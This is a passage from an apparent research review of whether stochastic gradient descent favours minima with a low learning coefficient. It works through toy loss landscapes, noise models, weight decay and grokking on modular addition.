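The noise is related to the learning coefficient through ∇Q. Where ∇Q is not zero, Q can serve as a coordinate, so the loss is a single square and λ = 1/2. Any minimum with a lower λ must therefore have ∇Q = 0. In these models, SGD has no noise at exactly the minima that the posterior prefers to those where ∇Q is not zero. SGD can stay at any such minimum it reaches, whether or not its λ is the lowest available.

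### Two minima separated by a barrier

The first one-dimensional landscape is (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ with w₀ = 1.8. It has a quadratic minimum at −w₀, where λ = 1/2, and a quartic one at +w₀, where λ = 1/4. Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima and trained each for 500 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. Almost all the runs in the quadratic valley crossed to the quartic one, and the fraction still in the quadratic valley fell exponentially with time. The posterior also favours the quartic minimum.

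The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that SGD prefers low λ. The quadratic minimum has λ = 1/2 for every w₀, yet Corlouer and Macé saw escapes only when w₀ was above about 1.6 and the learning rate was above about 0.007. Raising w₀ raises the barrier, which should make escape harder, but it also makes the minimum sharper, and the sharpness had the larger effect.

SGD probably escaped because its steps were too large for the valley. Gradient descent cannot settle in a quadratic valley if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. By Corlouer and Macé's gradient formula, the curvature at −w₀ is 32w₀⁴, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the valley is unstable above w₀ = 1.58, close to the threshold they observed. Their stated loss has an extra factor of 1/2, which would raise the limit to 1.88. The valley at w₀ = 1.8 would then be barely stable, and an unusual batch could start the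 escape.

In the other one-dimensional landscape, (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, both minima are degenerate, with a learning coefficient of 1/4 at −w₀ and 1/6 at +w₀. No run that began in the basin of −w₀ left it, with or without momentum. Near −w₀, Q is proportional to the square of the distance from the minimum, so ∇Q and the noise are proportional to the distance and vanish as the run converges.

More runs still ended at the minimum with the lower λ, because more of them started in its basin. The peak between the minima is at −w₀/5, so if starting points are spread evenly between the minima, 60% fall in the basin of the minimum with λ = 1/6. A count of endpoints would show a mild preference for low λ even though the noise had moved no run from one minimum to the other. The Bayesian preference here is also mild at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, the gap of 1/12 in λ multiplies the posterior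 odds by only 2.2.

### A line of minima with no barrier

The two-dimensional landscapes remove the barrier. They are

L₁ = (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² and L₂ = (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴

Both losses are zero only on the line w₁ = 0, and the origin is the most degenerate point on that line. Corlouer and Macé calculate λ for a loss w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂) as the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, which is twice the exponent in the volume law. Neither loss has this product form near the origin, so the coefficients there have to be calculated directly from the volume law.

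In polar coordinates, with the angle θ measured from the w₁-axis, L₁ = r⁶ cos²θ. The parameters with loss below ε extend to r = (ε/cos²θ)^(1/6), and their area is

½ ε^(1/3) ∫ |cos θ|^(−2/3) dθ

The integral is finite, so λ = 1/3 and m = 1 at the origin. Elsewhere on the line, L₁ behaves like a constant times w₁², so λ = 1/2.

For L₂ = r⁸ cos⁴θ, the same steps give an area of ½ ε^(1/4) ∫ |cos θ|^(−1) dθ. This integral diverges logarithmically in the direction of the line, but restricting the area to a small ball cuts off the divergence and leaves a factor of log(1/ε), so λ = 1/4 and m = 2 at the origin. Elsewhere on the line, L₂ behaves like a constant times w₁⁴, which gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The learning coefficient is therefore the same at the origin as on the rest of the line, and only the multiplicity favours the origin.

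Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs at random points on the line in each landscape and trained them for 5,000 steps. On L₁, the runs moved toward the origin but slowed as they approached and did not reach it in that time. On L₂, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the runs stayed spread out along the line, while the posterior became more concentrated at the origin as the number of examples grew.

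The noise formula accounts for both results. For L₁, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, and on the line ∇Q = (w₂², 0). The noise acts only across the line, and near the line L₁ is approximately w₂⁴w₁², the loss whose drift under noise with the Hessian as its covariance appeared in the previous section. For SGD with small steps, that drift is

average change in w₂ per step = −η² w₂³/B

At η = 0.01 and B = 20, moving from w₂ = 1 to 1/2 takes about 300,000 steps, and moving from 1/2 to 1/4 takes another 1.2 million.

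For L₂, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², and ∇Q is zero on the whole line, so a run that starts there cannot move. A run that starts nearby moves almost straight toward the line, because every step points along ∇Q. For example, a run from w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 1 meets the line at about w₂ = 0.995.

The noise even helps to trap the run. Near the line, each batch multiplies w₁ by a random factor close to 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks a number. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of it. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect with the equation dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB, in which θ tends to zero whenever μ is below ζ²/2. For L₂ the corresponding μ is zero, because the slope of the loss falls off as w₁³, so any amount of this noise makes w₁ tend to zero.

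### How strong is the counterexample?

L₂ shows that a difference in multiplicity can have no effect on SGD, but it doesn't show the same for a difference in λ. The posterior's preference for the origin also appears very slowly as n grows. For a flat prior with w₂ between −1 and 1 and a posterior proportional to exp(−nL), the table gives the posterior probability that w₂ lies within 0.1 of zero. The prior probability is 10%.

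| Landscape | n = 5,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 27% | 77% |
| L₂ | 15% | 30% |

So with the 5,000 examples in Corlouer and Macé's comparison, a posterior with this prior would still be fairly spread out along the line in L₂. Part of the contrast with SGD would become large only with far more examples.

Using (w₁² + w₂²)⁴ w₁⁴ instead makes the counterexample stronger. The volume law then gives λ = 1/6 at the origin and 1/4 elsewhere on the line. The corresponding Q is (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁², whose gradient is again zero on the whole line, so every batch gradient there is exactly zero and SGD cannot move along it. Corlouer and Macé did not run this case, but no simulation is needed. SGD can therefore stay forever at a minimum with a higher λ even when no barrier separates it from one with a lower λ.

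### Isotropic noise on the same landscapes

Langevin dynamics would reach the origin in all of these cases, because the noise produces a strong enough drift toward it. Larsson gives a heuristic rule that, for a loss x₁^(2a) x₂^(2b), noise across the x₁-axis produces a drift of −(a/b)/x₁ along that axis. For L₁ near the line, the rule gives −2/w₂, as for the earlier loss x₁⁴x₂². L₂ is approximately w₂⁴w₁⁴ there, so the rule gives −1/w₂, as for the earlier loss a²b².

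| | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| λ and m on the line | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1 |
| λ and m at the origin | 1/3, 1 | 1/4, 2 |
| SGD noise on the line | across the line, variance w₂⁴/B | none |
| Drift of SGD along the line | proportional to −w₂³ | none |
| Drift with isotropic noise | −2/w₂ | −1/w₂ |
| SGD | approaches the origin ever more slowly | stays where it meets the line |
| Isotropic noise | reaches the origin | reaches the origin |

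The loss, the minima and their coefficients are the same for both kinds of noise, so the dispute is about the form of the noise. Even on L₁, where both kinds move the parameters toward the origin, the pull from isotropic noise grows without limit near the origin, while the pull from SGD noise fades away.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain this difference for smooth sets of minima. When the noise covariance equals the Hessian, as it does with label noise, the drift lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. With isotropic noise, it lowers the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. On the line in L₁, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, proportional to w₂⁴. As w₂ approaches zero, the slope of w₂⁴ vanishes and the slope of log w₂⁴ becomes infinite.

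Their theorem requires the loss to rise quadratically in every direction away from the set of minima. L₁ violates this condition at the origin and L₂ violates it on the whole line, so the theorem does not determine where SGD ends up on either loss.

### Can label noise, momentum or weight decay restore movement?

Defenders of the Bayesian analogy can reply that practical training has other sources of movement, the most natural candidate being label noise. This is true on L₁, where without random targets the noise on the line would be zero and runs would stop there too. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) prove a similar result for a broad class of losses in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*. They consider runs of about 1/(ασ²) and 1/(α²σ²) steps, where α is the learning rate and σ² is the noise variance. In the limit of small steps, minibatch noise alone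 causes no movement along the zero-loss set on either timescale, while label noise causes a slow drift on the longer one.

But all of Corlouer and Macé's experiments already had label noise, since the targets were pure noise, and the runs on L₂ still got stuck. More label noise would not help, because noise in the targets is multiplied by ∇Q before it reaches the parameters.

Momentum adds a fraction of earlier steps to the current one. If all the gradients on the line are zero, a run that starts there stays put because it has no earlier steps to add, and one that arrives with some speed slows to a stop. Corlouer and Macé tested momentum on L₂ and on the one-dimensional landscape with two degenerate minima, and the runs got stuck in both.

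They report no runs with weight decay, but its effect on the line is easy to calculate. A decay coefficient γ multiplies w₂ by 1 − ηγ at each step. With η = γ = 0.01, a run on L₂ covers about 39% of its distance to the origin in 5,000 steps. So weight decay restores movement along the line, and that movement ends at the origin, the most degenerate point.

Weight decay leads to the most degenerate point only because that point also has the smallest weights. If one shifts L₂ so that this point lies at w₂ = 1, weight decay carries a run that starts at w₂ = 2 past it to w₂ = 0, an ordinary point of the line. Under isotropic noise, the pull toward the degenerate point grows without limit near that point, so it overcomes weight decay there. Weight decay therefore cannot replace the missing noise in general, although it could favour low λ in networks where small weights and low λ occur together.

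### When vanishing noise helps

Noise that depends on position can also find a sparse solution that isotropic noise misses. HaoChen and colleagues study a model that predicts with the squares of its weights and has far more weights than training examples, where the true solution uses only a few of the weights. They prove that SGD with label noise recovers this solution even from a large initialization, given enough examples and a suitable learning rate schedule. Langevin dynamics fails even in the simplest case, where all the true weights are zero. If there are at most a third as many examples as weights, the integral of its density exp(−L/T) is usually infinite, so it has no equilibrium distribution.

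HaoChen and colleagues attribute the difference to a drift toward regions where the noise is weaker. They saw a similar contrast in an image classifier trained with large batches. Adding label noise raised its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, to the level of small-batch training, whereas the best-tuned isotropic noise raised it by about 2 points.

Given these results, one should read the toy landscapes as cases where SGD ends where the noise is zero. On L₁, the noise vanishes only at the origin, and SGD moves there. On L₂, it vanishes on the whole line, and SGD stops at the first point on the line it reaches, so the starting point matters. HaoChen and colleagues did not calculate λ, so their experiments cannot show whether weaker noise and lower λ usually occur together.

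Chen and colleagues identify sets of weights in ordinary networks where the noise vanishes in some directions. If a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, then its gradient is zero on every batch and its weights stay at zero. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Chen and colleagues find that noise can pull SGD toward such sets, even when these are saddle points or local maxima of the training loss, and they observe vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained networks.

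A solution with a dead neuron behaves like a smaller network and will often have a lower λ, so this attraction could produce the preference that singular learning theory predicts. But the strength of the attraction depends on the curvature and noise near the set, so two sets with the same λ can attract SGD to different degrees, and a set with a lower λ may not attract it at all.

### Noise in larger networks

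Corlouer returned to the question with Semler and colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. The noise covariance in these networks also has an exact formula, which splits into two terms as it does in the toy models. The first depends on the remaining error and vanishes at a perfect fit. The second comes from label noise and depends on products of the weight matrices, so it can vanish only where those products do.

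For a two-layer network with aligned and balanced weights and no label noise, the noise in a component of strength w is proportional to (s − w)²w², where s is its target strength. It is zero before learning starts, peaks when the component is half learned, and returns to zero at the end. In experiments without label noise, the largest component ended almost exactly at its target, while simulated isotropic noise left it more spread out. A simulation with position-dependent noise produced an intermediate spread, which Corlouer and colleagues attribute to its finite time steps. These results support the account of the noise, but they concern how tightly a run settles on one fitted function and don't compare solutions with different λ.

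In nonlinear networks the noise is no longer proportional to the Hessian. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, compared the two within fully connected layers and found that the noise variance grows as a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature would then have between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the noise variance. The exact formula from the toy models therefore does not hold, but the noise is still weaker in flatter directions, as those models predict, and for cross-entropy it is even weaker than they predict. The fit covers only directions with measurable curvature, while the most important case for λ is exactly zero curvature.

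Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether real runs stop moving between valleys, in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with SGD. At various times they copied the network and trained the copy with the full gradient, which has no noise, so the copy descended into whichever valley the run then occupied. Copies from early in training ended at solutions that made different test errors. After a certain time, all copies made nearly the same errors, so the run had settled in one valley. In most settings it settled by the first epoch with perfect training accuracy.

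This supports the idea that fading noise fixes the outcome, and it suggests that SGD often settles into one valley before the candidates have equal loss. If so, the run could no longer switch valleys by the time the free-energy comparison of equal-loss minima applied.

But runs from the same initial weights ended in several distinct valleys, so the starting point alone did not decide the outcome. Before the commitment, the copies reached progressively flatter valleys. Yang and colleagues reproduce this drift in a model with two parabolic valleys of equal depth, using noise that grows with curvature. Both valleys in that model have the same λ, so the drift is toward lower curvature, not lower λ. In the digit networks, the team measured flatness from the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues and did not estimate λ.

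## The view that training prefers small weights or low curvature, and a low coefficient follows

In Yang and colleagues' model, SGD moved to the flatter of two valleys with the same λ. Runs may end at a low λ for a similar reason. Training may favour small weights or low curvature, and if solutions with those properties usually have a low λ too, λ would predict where runs end without causing them to end there.

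### Circuit efficiency

The best-known argument about small weights comes from work on grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that produces a network's outputs. In their account, one network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and it adds their outputs together.

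These outputs are logits, the scores a network gives to each possible answer. Once all the training answers are right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy loss, so minimising that loss increases the weights while weight decay shrinks them. The more efficient circuit produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). It therefore has a smaller weight-decay penalty at equal training loss, and training can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening it and weakening the other circuit. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

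Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. A circuit of strength s needs a norm of s^(1/κ) P, where P is its norm at strength one and κ stands for the number of layers. The training loss depends only on the total strength s_G + s_M of the generalising and memorising circuits, but the penalty is proportional to

s_G^(2/κ) P_G² + s_M^(2/κ) P_M²

With κ = 1, the split with the lowest weight-decay penalty is a mixture in which a circuit with half the norm gets four times the strength. With κ = 2, all the strength goes to the more efficient circuit. Above 2, a purely memorising network is also at a local minimum, because adding a small amount of the generalising circuit raises the penalty more than weakening the memorising circuit lowers it. Weight decay alone then can't start the switch to the generalising circuit, even if that circuit is more efficient.

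A circuit that implements a general rule can handle new examples without needing larger weights, whereas a memorising circuit has to store each one. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorisation becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, and that the two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because it multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor.

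To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random labels. To measure the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which a known trigonometric algorithm produced over 95% of the logit norm. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but stayed flat in those that had learned the rule. Results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks could need less weight norm for the same logit than generalising ones.

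They also found that grokking can be reversed. Networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 pairs went back to memorising when training continued on a small enough subset. Test accuracy dropped sharply at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested. In another experiment, they trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly ended with partial generalisation, and others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

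The reversal is strong evidence because Varma and colleagues predicted it, and because it is hard to explain if grokking is only the slow discovery of a rule. But it doesn't show that the norm is responsible. Storing more answers may also constrain more parameters, which could raise λ for memorisation and produce a similar threshold. Varma and colleagues did not estimate λ.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical size at about 25% of the pairs, above the 12% to 16% used in the partial-grokking runs. They trained for at most 30,000 epochs, so their figure may reflect limited training time rather than the relative efficiency of the circuits.

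### Early and late biases

Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) that a late switch occurs when training networks where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. They assume a large initial weight scale α and a small weight decay γ. At first, the weights are so large that a tiny change in their direction can fit the data. During this early phase, the network behaves like a linear model whose features depend only on the initial weights.

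Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to αe^(−γt), so they reach ordinary size at about t = (log α)/γ. Around that time the network moves from its first solution to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm. In classification, these are the conditions for the largest margin at a given norm. The proof doesn't guarantee that the new solution is globally optimal.

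Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on a 97 × 97 multiplication table, training on 5% of the entries with α = 10, γ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss fell after roughly a million steps. The formula gives a switch after about 230,000 steps, which is reasonable agreement for a formula that is exact only as α goes to infinity.

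A smaller norm does not always mean better generalisation. On a dataset built to suit the early bias, test accuracy reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing, when the late bias took over.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) and *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) later extended the theory. Both proved that when the weight decay γ is very small, training first reaches a set of minima, then moves slowly along it in the direction that lowers the weight norm fastest. The slow phase takes time of order 1/γ. In Musat's experiments on modular addition, the updates matched this direction most closely during grokking.

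In both theorems, λ is constant along the path. Boursier and colleagues assume that the loss rises quadratically in the same number of directions, k, at every minimum, which gives λ = k/2. Musat proves that if a smooth network has at least as many parameters as training outputs (N), then for almost every choice of targets, all N outputs can move independently at every point of the zero-loss set. The training loss therefore has λ = N/2 throughout the set.

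Musat's smallest example has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly brings the weights to about (0, 2). Weight decay then moves them along the zero-loss line to about (1, 1), the only point on the line that adds other numbers correctly. λ and the curvature are constant along the line, so only the norm can explain why training ends near (1, 1).

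Musat's theorem holds for almost every set of targets, but data that follow a rule may be an exception. Suppose a small part of the network, with fewer than N parameters, can fit all the data while every other neuron is switched off, with zero weights and zero output. The outputs cannot all move independently at that solution, so λ can fall below N/2. The theorem does not rule this out, because such a small part can produce only a negligible fraction of all possible targets. Weight decay could then lower λ as a side effect of switching neurons off.

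### Drift toward lower curvature

SGD can also move along the zero-loss set without weight decay. As the previous section explained, label noise causes a drift that lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, its trace. Li and colleagues prove that if the noise covariance is c times the Hessian H, the drift along the set is

dY = −(c/4) ∇tr(H) dt

where the gradient is taken along the set and one unit of time is 1/η² steps.

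Like Boursier and colleagues, they assume that the loss rises quadratically in the same number of directions at every minimum. This makes λ and m constant along the set of minima, so the drift cannot be toward lower λ.

Li and colleagues apply the result to a model whose output is the sum of (u_j² − v_j²)z_j over d inputs z_j, where only k of the inputs matter. SGD with label noise finds the true solution from about k log d examples, whereas gradient descent from a large initialization needs about d. For inputs of ±1, the trace is four times the squared weight norm, so in this model lowering the curvature is the same as lowering the norm.

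A lower λ does not explain this success either. With N < d examples, λ is N/2 wherever all the weights are non-zero. For typical inputs, the volume law gives the same λ and m at the sparse solution, where u_j = v_j = 0 for each unused input. For each of these inputs, the weight pairs (u_j, v_j) with |u_j² − v_j²| < δ cover an area of order δ log(1/δ), but when averaged along the zero-loss set, the logarithms change only the constant in the volume law.

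*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) strengthened the theory by proving that, for one class of networks, SGD with label noise comes close to the lowest trace anywhere on the zero-loss set. But *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) found that Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, lowers a different measure of curvature than SGD does.

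### When norm, curvature and λ disagree

Scaling the loss or rescaling a network's weights leaves λ unchanged, as the first section showed, but can change the curvature. For example, the loss aw² has curvature 2a but λ = 1/2 for every a > 0. Rescaling the weights can also change the norm, as the first two rows of the table show for the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The last two rows compare minima at the origin of two other losses.

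| Minimum | Squared norm | Hessian trace | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² at (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂ − 1)² at (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 200.02 | 1/2 |
| 100a², with b free | 0 | 200 | 1/2 |
| 0.01(a² + b²) | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the flatter minimum has the higher λ. If the prior is uniform for a and b between −1 and 1, a Bayesian learner needs more than about 785,000 examples to favour 100a², the minimum with the lower λ. With fewer, the posterior favours the flatter one.

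Curvature contributes a term to the free energy that stays constant as the dataset grows. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, this term is half the logarithm of the product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Isotropic noise lowers this product as it moves the parameters along the zero-loss set. A preference for flat minima at realistic dataset sizes is therefore compatible with the Bayesian view. Only comparing curvature with the learning coefficient λ can show which of the two matters, so Cullen and colleagues track the Hessian trace alongside λ̂ during grokking.

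### Is weight decay just a prior?

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that it already includes weight decay, as a prior. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance s², minus the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

n L_n(w) + |w|²/(2s²)

Gradient descent on L_n + (γ/2)|w|² minimises the same quantity if γ = 1/(ns²), so a fixed prior corresponds to a weight decay that shrinks as the dataset grows. The prior's contribution to the free energy doesn't depend on n, so λ log n eventually outweighs it. If γ stays fixed, the penalty contributes nγ|w|²/2 to the free energy, which grows faster than λ log n.

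The table compares these terms for two zero-loss solutions, one whose λ is lower by 0.5 and one whose squared norm is lower by 10.

| Difference in free energy | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From λ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| From a fixed prior, s = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From fixed weight decay, γ = 0.0001 | 5 | 500 |

A constant term can still be large. If the squared norms differ by 1,000, the fixed prior contributes 500, and a gap of 0.5 in λ outweighs that only when log n exceeds 1,000, which would require a larger dataset than any that exists.

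Fixed weight decay also changes the loss that λ is computed from. On Musat's line λ is 1/2, but adding (γ/2)|w|² to the loss leaves a single minimum with λ = 1. The free-energy formula must then use the coefficient of the penalised loss, so the ranking of solutions can change.

The reply works less well for AdamW, the optimizer that Varma and colleagues used. AdamW rescales the loss gradient for each weight but applies weight decay without that rescaling. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that this decoupled decay breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. With plain SGD, decoupled decay is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss.

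### Training without weight decay

If weight decay leads training to the generalising solution, removing it should prevent grokking. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), runs without weight decay did not grok. But Varma and colleagues acknowledge that others had seen grokking without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar regularising effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many of the failures to rounding errors. Without weight decay, the logits grow until the computer rounds the contributions of the wrong answers to zero. The gradient for the correct answer then vanishes, and learning stops. When they replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked modular addition without weight decay, and the weight norm rose substantially.

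These runs used the full training set at every step, so they had no SGD noise. They therefore also count against explanations that require such noise, such as the one in *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025), which treats grokking as a random walk along the zero-loss set toward its wider regions.

Circuit efficiency depends on the norm needed to produce a given logit, so a rising norm does not refute the efficiency explanation. If doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by four, a network can have larger weights and still be more efficient. Lyu and colleagues point out that training can raise the margin relative to the norm even without weight decay. In their modular-addition runs without weight decay, networks eventually generalised perfectly, but without a sharp jump.

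In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights rather than a small ordinary norm. In the sparse case, the networks generalised even though the ordinary norm rose. Sparse and low-rank solutions may also have a low λ, but these experiments did not test that.

Grokking also doesn't begin at one fixed norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they grokked. But in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the norm at grokking rose from about 49 to 63 as weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3. The norm can therefore help predict when a given setup will grok, but it isn't a fixed property of the generalising solution.

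Weight decay may matter more for keeping a generalising solution than for finding it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), networks trained without weight decay grokked, then lost test accuracy as their weight norm kept rising, while a weight decay of 0.01 kept accuracy stable. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) similarly finds that, in a solvable model, delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given test target.

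None of these experiments isolates the effect of λ. With cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling after the model classifies every training example correctly, so the solutions do not have exactly equal loss. A cleaner test would use squared error, no weight decay, and label noise to keep SGD moving after it has fitted the data.

### Pairs that norm and λ rank in opposite orders

If the earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴ is shifted to w₁²(w₂ − 2)⁴, the minimum with the smallest norm no longer has the lowest λ. The origin has norm 0 and λ = 1/2, while every point on the line w₂ = 2 has λ = 1/4 and a norm of at least 2. When a run is on the line w₁ = 0 with w₂ between 0 and 2, weight decay pulls it toward the origin and isotropic noise pulls it toward the crossing with the line w₂ = 2. Curvature also falls toward the crossing, so separating the effect of curvature from that of λ requires a different pair of minima,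 such as the last two in the first table of this section.

In real networks, a fair test has to compare the smallest norm each solution can have after its layers are rescaled. If one solution's layers were rescaled to make its norm larger, weight decay would undo the rescaling without changing the function.

Varma and colleagues' reversal experiment could supply such pairs. Just below the critical dataset size, the memorising solution should have the smaller norm for the same logits. If the generalising solution still had the lower λ̂ there, the return to memorising would show that weight decay outweighed any preference for low λ. If the norm and λ̂ rankings switched at the same dataset size, the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

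## Modular arithmetic: does training move from a higher to a lower coefficient?

Researchers can also use modular addition, the task in Varma and colleagues' reversal experiment, to check whether λ̂ falls when a network goes from memorising to generalising. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime, and must output a + b modulo p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the operation to moving around a clock. The whole addition table has only p² entries, one for each possible input.

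Power and colleagues reported grokking on small algorithmic tasks of this kind in 2022. In a typical run from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer trained on 1,404 of the 2,809 pairs for p = 53 passed 99% accuracy on those pairs at epoch 93 but didn't pass 90% on the remaining pairs until epoch 1,637. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times, which is about 18 for this run.

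How networks fit data early in training partly explains the delay. As in Lyu and colleagues' theory, the network at first behaves like a linear model with features fixed by its initial weights. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that such models need a constant fraction of the whole table to learn modular addition. To generalise from less, the network has to change its hidden features, which it does after fitting the training set. Between the two events the training loss is low and changes little, so we can test whether λ̂ falls during that time.

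### The rise and fall of λ̂

Cullen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation. The input x is a list of 2p numbers, all zero except for a one marking a and another marking b. The output is

f(x) = Σ_j v_j (w_j · x)²

where w_j holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron j and v_j its p outgoing weights. The loss is half the squared error, after subtracting each output's average error so that a constant output cannot help.

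In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues used p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, which gives 162,816 weights. They trained on 40% of the table, about 1,124 pairs, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵. A baseline run lasted 100,000 epochs. They computed λ̂ from the training pairs alone and averaged the curves over 100 random seeds.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy (accuracy on the held-out pairs) stayed low for a long time. During this delay, λ̂ rose to a peak. It then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy stayed almost unchanged. The λ̂ curve looked similar for other values of p and other widths, learning rates and weight decays.

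The Hessian trace followed λ̂ closely through the transition, and both peaked before the network generalised. Afterwards, λ̂ continued to fall until it levelled off, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's internal representation while the remaining active directions became sharper.

They interpret the whole pattern as a move from a memorising region with higher λ to a generalising region with lower λ, and say it is consistent with a preference for lower λ. This interpretation holds only if the memorising solution has the higher λ, which can be checked using the formulas they derive for both solutions.

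### Do the formulas put the solutions in that order?

For memorisation, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. The network is then linear in its trainable weights, and λ is half the number of independent directions in which those weights change the outputs. They bound it as

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

where K is the number of hidden neurons.

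For generalisation they count what each neuron can do. A neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but doubling w_j and dividing v_j by four leaves its output unchanged, so it has 3p − 1 useful directions. If every neuron is active and all these directions are independent, a case they call generic, then

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

The table gives the values for the main experiment, along with two limits that follow from counting outputs.

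| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, frozen features, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, frozen features, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic case | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Limit for the loss on the whole table | p³/2 | 74,438.5 |
| Limit for the loss on 1,124 training pairs | 1,124p/2 | 29,786 |

Taken at face value, the formulas give the generalising solution between about 3 and 29 times the λ of the memorising one, so a preference for low λ would keep the network memorising.

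However, the generalising figure cannot be right for this task. The whole table has 53³ = 148,877 output values. At a smooth minimum, λ is half the number of independent ways to change the outputs, so it cannot exceed 74,438.5. The generic formula exceeds this limit because it treats the network as a function of arbitrary inputs. Each output is then a symmetric 106 × 106 matrix with 5,671 free entries, but the task has only 2,809 inputs. Different matrices can give the same outputs on all of these inputs, and the formula counts the differences between them as if they affected the loss.

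Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value and say that a trained network may have a lower λ. If the solution uses only K_eff distinct neurons, they replace K with K_eff, which gives 79 K_eff here. This value is certain to be below the memorising range only if K_eff is 35 or less, and it cannot be below it if K_eff is 344 or more.

A network of width 35 is too small to fit the data exactly. The training targets have 53 columns, one per possible answer, and after centring they span 52 dimensions. The outputs are combinations of the hidden activations, so zero loss requires at least 52 active neurons. The published bounds therefore never guarantee that the generalising solution has the lower λ.

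With random incoming weights, the squared activations can span every possible 53 × 53 table, so 1,024 of them are independent and the memorising solution's λ equals its upper bound of 27,136. The generalising solution would then have the lower λ whenever K_eff is between 52 and 343.

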